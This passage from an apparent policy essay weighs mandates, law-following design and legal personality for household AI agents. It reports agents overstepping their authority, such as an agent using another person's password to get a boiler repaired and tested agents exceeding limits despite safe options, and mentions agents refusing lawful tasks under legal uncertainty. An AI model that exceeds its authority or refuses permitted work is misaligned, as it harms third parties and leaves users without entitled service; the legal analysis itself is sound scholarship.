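### Goals that don't exist when the user signs

An inferred goal is hard to specify in advance because it depends on later facts. Nobody could have included the oven part in the mandate before the recall. A list of forbidden acts has the same weakness as a list of permitted ones. Maya would not have thought to forbid her agent from logging in as somebody else's employee, because she had no reason to think it could.

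A more promising approach is to limit the consequences and leave the tasks open. Maya might authorise anything useful for the household that:

- adds no more than £40 to her spending
- commits her to nothing that she can't leave for free
- reveals nothing about other people
- uses only logins that she has supplied

The agent would have to ask her about everything else. These four conditions would still have stopped all four acts while allowing the oven appointment and a cheaper tariff with no exit fee. They are also short enough for a person to read.

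Some of these limits could apply by default, as the exclusion of gifts does under the Uniform Power of Attorney Act. A statute on AI agents could exclude exit fees and other people's medical details from an agent's authority unless the user chose otherwise. Most users would probably never change the defaults, so whoever wrote them would decide how much authority most agents had.

Limits on consequences don't prevent every unwelcome inference. Suppose the agent reads Maya's pharmacy receipts, infers that she is pregnant and orders a £12 book on pregnancy. It has met all four conditions, but Dan opens the parcel, and she can't make him forget what was in it. She might object more to the inference than to the purchase. She could forbid inferences about health, but then the agent couldn't infer a friend's nut allergy before planning a dinner.

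The agent also has to judge whether an act meets the conditions. A payment limit is easy to enforce outside the model, but applying a condition such as "reveals nothing about other people" requires some understanding of what a message implies. For example, "The flat will be empty on Thursday" reveals a little about Dan too.

Such a mandate would at least help to divide responsibility. Interface considers whether, when an agent misinterprets an ambiguous instruction, the user should have worded it more carefully or the developer should have built an agent that copes with ambiguity. With a mandate, Maya could reasonably answer for the limits she chose, and the provider for any act beyond them. Responsibility for unwanted acts within those limits, such as ordering the book, would remain in dispute.

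### Agents designed to follow the law

A mandate mainly protects the person who signs it. Warner's draft likewise forbids foreseeable harm to the user, but not to others, such as her landlord. An agent completely loyal to Maya might have used the employee's password because it got her boiler repaired sooner.

"Law-Following AI", a Fordham Law Review paper by Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law and AI and his co-authors, aims to prevent AI agents from breaking the law for their principals. It calls an agent that would do so an "AI henchman". According to The Regulatory Review's summary, the paper proposes that developers design agents for high-stakes settings to refuse illegal actions, even when those actions would advance the principal's goals. It also proposes that the law place duties directly on the agents, without necessarily making them legal persons.

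O'Keefe and his co-authors don't expect programmers to translate every statute into code, because AI systems can already reason about laws written in ordinary language. Future agents may be able to identify the applicable law, keep up with changes and seek help in difficult cases.

This approach suits agents that choose their own tasks, because the developer doesn't have to predict them. An agent could recognise that it shouldn't use another person's password even if its developer had never thought of lettings portals. But hacking offences depend on what a person knows, so the agent would need a workable test. One option is to consider whether a human who knew everything in the agent's records would be committing an offence. Under that test, Maya's agent would have had to stop, because it had the email that showed whose password it was.

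The main objection to requiring agents to obey the law is that the law is often unclear, so an agent has to decide what it means. In *Amazon v Perplexity*, two courts reached opposite results within five months. Between the two rulings, a cautious law-following agent would probably have refused to shop on Amazon for a customer. If agents refuse whenever the law is uncertain, any company can keep them out by making an aggressive legal claim, but agents that go ahead whenever they find a respectable argument that an action is legal won't be much safer than current ones.

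O'Keefe and his co-authors suggest that an agent ask for help, which works well in rare and serious cases. It is less practical for an agent that runs 48 times a day and encounters data protection questions in every inbox. Their focus on high-stakes settings reduces this problem but may also leave out household agents like Maya's.

An agent that knows a rule may still break it. The agents that Zhang and colleagues tested sometimes overstepped even when they had a safe way to complete the task. A person or company would also have to be legally responsible for any duty placed on software, since an agent can't pay compensation. In practice, the duty would be a standard for judging the developer's design. That would still be useful, because a court could compare the agent's act with what the law required without having to find out what anyone at the company intended.

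### Limited legal personality

Some scholars would give AI agents a limited legal status of their own. Companies have legal personality without having minds, so the idea doesn't depend on whether software is conscious. The German legal theorist Gunther Teubner proposes partial legal capacity, under which an agent could make binding declarations for its principal without holding a full set of rights. This would remove the difficulty in the Restatement of Agency, under which a program can't be an agent. Acts within the agent's authority would bind the principal, but acts beyond it might not.

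Another version would give the agent money, perhaps in a registered fund from which people it harmed could claim. Scholars often cite a precedent in Roman law, under which an enslaved person had no legal personality but could trade with a fund called the *peculium*. Creditors could generally recover from the owner up to the value of that fund. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, supports letting AI systems hold property and make contracts, but for a different reason. It argues that advanced systems with something to lose would have more reason to cooperate with people.

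The strongest argument against these proposals is Desai and Riedl's concern that companies would use legal personality to avoid liability. If Maya's agent had a £500 fund and the law allowed claims only against the agent, Helen would recover only £500 of her £2,000. A legislature could prevent that by keeping the provider liable as well, but Helen would then gain little from being able to sue the agent. Compulsory insurance would provide the money without creating a new legal person. Interface recommends a scheme modelled on the one for automated vehicles, in which an insurer pays the victim promptly and then recovers the money from whoever was responsible.

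Legislators have mostly rejected legal personality for AI. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they caused. More than 150 experts opposed the idea in an open letter the following year. By 2020 Parliament had concluded that AI systems didn't need legal personality.

Some American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI by statute. Idaho did so in 2022, in a law that also denies personhood to animals and environmental elements, and Utah passed a similar law in 2024. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025, House Bill 469, would declare AI systems nonsentient and prevent them from owning property, serving as company officers or marrying. Such laws would block Salib and Goldstein's proposal and any fund that belonged to the agent, but they wouldn't stop a state from recognising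 mandates, because a mandate records what a user has authorised and the law can treat the software as the user's tool.
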